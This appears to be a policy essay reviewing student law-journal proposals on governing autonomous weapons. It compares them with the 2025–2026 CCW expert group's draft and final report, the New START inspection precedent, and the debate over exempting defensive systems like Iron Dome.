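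Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which Alexander doesn't discuss, would be a better foundation. It already requires parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin draws on this and related duties to argue that states must design legal compliance into military AI, test what they buy from private firms, and stop or rethink a project that can't be made to comply. In her view, a state can break the law during development, before anyone is hurt. Impact assessments could help ensure that these reviews are repeated regularly and better documented. Alexander's hope that the assessments would also inform the public seems optimistic for secret weapons.

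### Inspecting software

The most ambitious part of Tier II is a commission that would regularly inspect each state's autonomous weapons. Alexander cites the precedent of New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

Inspections under the treaty he cited as a working model stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, months before he cited the treaty, and it expired in February 2026.

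The comparison with New START would be difficult even if the treaty had thrived. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and changing that number takes time and equipment, whereas an autonomous weapon's software can be changed minutes after inspectors leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with copies in the field, but they would need access to those copies. They could also check for a working abort switch, read test records and watch the weapon handle situations they choose.

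None of this would show that the weapon complies with IHL. Bo notes that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, and that states haven't agreed on an acceptable error rate. Boutin adds that even developers usually can't explain why a machine-learning system produced a given result.

Rivals would have good reasons to refuse to show each other their weapons' code. An adversary that studied a targeting model might learn how to fool it, a risk that doesn't arise when inspectors count warheads. Small changes to an image can make recognition software fail, and a flaw in one copy is likely to exist in every identical copy, so a government that opened its code to an adversary could put its whole fleet at risk. States also have some reason to want outside testing, since one hidden flaw could cause many wrongful attacks at once. They might accept narrower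 checks, such as whether a weapon has an abort switch or can operate only within a fixed area.

### Would a world AI organization help?

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, following a Chinese initiative of July 2025. It also borrows from nuclear governance, but takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. States would first sign a general convention, then add protocols as they reached agreement. The organization would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries gain access to AI.

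This is more durable than Alexander's commission, which would depend on a few rivals staying on good terms. But the proposal covers only civilian AI and leaves military uses to separate treaties, so it wouldn't provide for weapons inspections. It could help indirectly, because much military AI also has civilian uses.

History suggests that even the civilian version would be hard to achieve. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, recounts how campaigners in the first half of the twentieth century tried to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Both efforts failed, although more modest oversight followed. The essay also cites a UN advisory body's finding that seven rich countries had joined all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states had joined none.

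## Have the journal's articles influenced the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Nothing suggests that the journal's articles have influenced the talks. Web searches by author and topic found no later work that cites either of the two essays on autonomous weapons. The searches did not cover the UN's document library or the papers of the Red Cross and campaign groups, which could contain citations. But the text that states agreed in September 2026 adopts neither essay's main proposal, and older sources better explain the similarities between the essays and the talks.

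### What a missing citation can show

The lack of a citation doesn't prove that the articles had no influence, because diplomatic texts rarely name their sources. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts, has no footnotes, so a scholar could have supplied a whole sentence of it without being credited. A delegate might also use an essay's argument in a closed meeting without naming the source.

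The public record gives some idea of what delegates cite. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, covers the first morning of the group's final session, on 31 August. None of the first two dozen speakers on the draft cited a law review. The United States referred to a human rights treaty, India to the group's own reports from 2017 and 2019, and the Holy See to Pope Leo XIV. INHR, which runs expert dialogues on military AI, promoted its own list of 25 principles.

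The final wording is much easier to trace to governments than to the journal's articles. On 31 August the draft definition did not require a weapon to be lethal. Russia, the United States, China and India wanted it to, while France and Switzerland were opposed. The final version covers systems that engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The United States also asked the group to drop "functionally integrated" and to write "human being" instead of "human", and the final version does both. Because any of these governments could have blocked the report, they had leverage over its wording that no author had.

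Distinctive language would be better evidence of an essay's influence than a shared idea, but the December 2025 draft contains neither "guardian robots" nor "tit for tat", the two most recognizable phrases in Anugrah. The essays could have influenced the draft, since the group began work on it in 2024, after both had come out. But they are short online pieces by students, and the phrases are most likely absent because few delegates, if any, have read the essays.

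### How a Harvard report reached the UN

Legal research can reach the talks, and one of the clearest examples also comes from Harvard Law School, though not from its journals. Human Rights Watch and the school's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the standards of IHL and would remove other safeguards for civilians, such as a soldier's compassion. It called for a treaty to ban these weapons.

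In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cited *Losing Humanity* in a report to the Human Rights Council that urged governments to adopt moratoria on autonomous weapons. The same month, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November, CCW states agreed to hold their first meeting on the subject.

This sequence doesn't prove that *Losing Humanity* caused the CCW decision. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in the same week as the report, so governments were already thinking about the problem. Still, the citation is real, and the campaign has kept raising the authors' demands in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots spoke on 31 August 2026, urging states not to let anyone weaken the text in the name of consensus.

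In 2013, the Harvard National Security Journal published two replies, one by Schmitt and one by Schmitt and Thurnher. Both men worked at the US Naval War College, so their arguments could easily reach American military lawyers, whether or not delegates in Geneva read them.

The substance of the talks has ended up closer to the replies than to *Losing Humanity*. The December 2025 draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with IHL, and it allows the rest under conditions. This resembles Schmitt's distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses, but Additional Protocol I already contained rules of both kinds, so the drafters didn't need to get the distinction from him.

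Russia's position is also similar to the replies. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that there are no convincing arguments for further restrictions. Russia is developing such weapons, so it has its own reasons to take this position.

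### Resolution L.56 and the 2026 deadline

Anugrah refers to a 2023 UN resolution, "Lethal autonomous weapons systems", by its draft number, L.56. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as Resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

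The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons and report back. It did not open treaty negotiations or set a deadline for them. The 2026 target came from the Secretary-General, António Guterres. In July 2023 he called for a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the call that October with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

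States have missed that target, although support for action has stayed broad. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for another UN resolution on 29 October 2026, nearly the same number as backed L.56 in committee. Such votes can't settle much in Geneva, where the CCW works by consensus and one state can block a decision.

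### What states decided in 2026

The CCW held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 before the Group of Governmental Experts took over, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Some governments also organized conferences elsewhere, and *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* lists Austria, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone among the hosts in 2023 and 2024.

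In 2023 CCW states gave the group the new task of drafting, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. Over three years the group held 30 days of formal meetings under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded its text as a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

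The group adopted its report on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and far-reaching changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch expressed similar regret in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) but judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The next step was a mandate for those negotiations. In October seven countries proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower plan with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

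Early on 21 November, after five days of talks that ran into overtime, the 128 parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express reports in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

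States have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most want it to be, but the United States and Russia are reluctant. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". That seems fair to anyone who expected a treaty mandate, but governments now have a common text and a target date, neither of which they had in 2023.

### Are defensive weapons exempt?

The 2026 text does not exempt them, and the group rejected the kind of definition that Anugrah's separate category would need.

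The question had already come up in Geneva. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech about the group's work, the chair named the inclusion or exclusion of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points. The December 2025 draft included the phrase "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but did not specify the types. On 31 August 2026, China asked the group to leave out weapons that have existed for a long time, and Italy preferred to postpone any exclusions until later negotiations.

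EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the description of autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 of the final report depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. Shortly before the group adopted it, the chair read out how delegations should understand it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the description does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria but had not adopted them.

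Anugrah's category depends on a weapon's purpose, so it fits poorly with this approach. An Iron Dome interceptor that could bring down a crewed aircraft, as Patriot interceptors did, would seem to qualify under this approach even if its makers meant it to hit only rockets.

The text excludes a system when the people carrying out an attack choose the specific target or specific group of targets. This exclusion would not cover an Iron Dome battery that fires by itself. The chair explained that choosing a class of targets is not enough if the system then decides which members to engage, and "incoming rockets" is a class. A battery whose operator has to approve each shot would probably be excluded.

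The description may also cover more than the battery. EJIL: Talk! points out that the final wording applies to components merely "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A distant radar that sometimes passes data to an interceptor might then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to include it in their legal reviews.

None of this would ban Iron Dome. As Pakistan's delegate stressed, the paragraph only describes the systems under discussion, and the prohibitions come later. Under the December 2025 draft, states would have to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter, use them only against military objects and make sure someone can switch them off in time. A battery that shoots at rockets over one city can meet those conditions more easily than a drone searching for tanks. The draft also called for training and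 for measures against automation bias, both of which would have helped Patriot crews in 2003. An exemption for defensive systems might remove these duties.

In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. This is a better way to protect systems like Iron Dome, which could stay in use without a special category because a rocket in flight is such an object. The ICRC first recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in 2021, three years before Anugrah's essay, so he can't have been the source. Stop Killer Robots noted on 31 August that the group's draft did not deal with such weapons.

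### Two tiers of weapons, or two tiers of rules

Brazil, speaking for a group of about 40 states, described the UN's two-tier approach as prohibiting some systems and regulating the design and use of others. Under the December 2025 draft, states may not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. They may use others under human judgement and control, with limits on targets, duration and area.

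Alexander sorts legal instruments into a non-binding tier and a binding one, and a single weapon could fall under both. There is no reason to think the shared word "tier" is more than a coincidence. In May 2021, more than two years before his essay, the ICRC had already proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

The two schemes could be combined. Turkey said the group's text should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one. If that view prevails, states could end up with a document that is non-binding, like Alexander's first tier, and sorts weapons into the UN's two groups.

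Some details of the December 2025 draft do match Alexander's concerns. Under the draft, states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and should reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets. These worries were common long before he wrote. The group has also drawn on its own earlier work. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September 2026 that part of the paragraph on control measures was essentially the language of the group's 2023 report.

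That draft omits Alexander's more ambitious ideas, such as an inspection commission and sanctions for developers. It calls for states to carry out legal reviews and encourages them to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also leaves open whether an attack made by honest mistake breaches IHL.

The final week of talks moved further from Alexander's position. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with IHL. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing because some delegations would not accept the word "shall" and a softer "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Turkey then stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which Alexander's inspectors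 would need to see.
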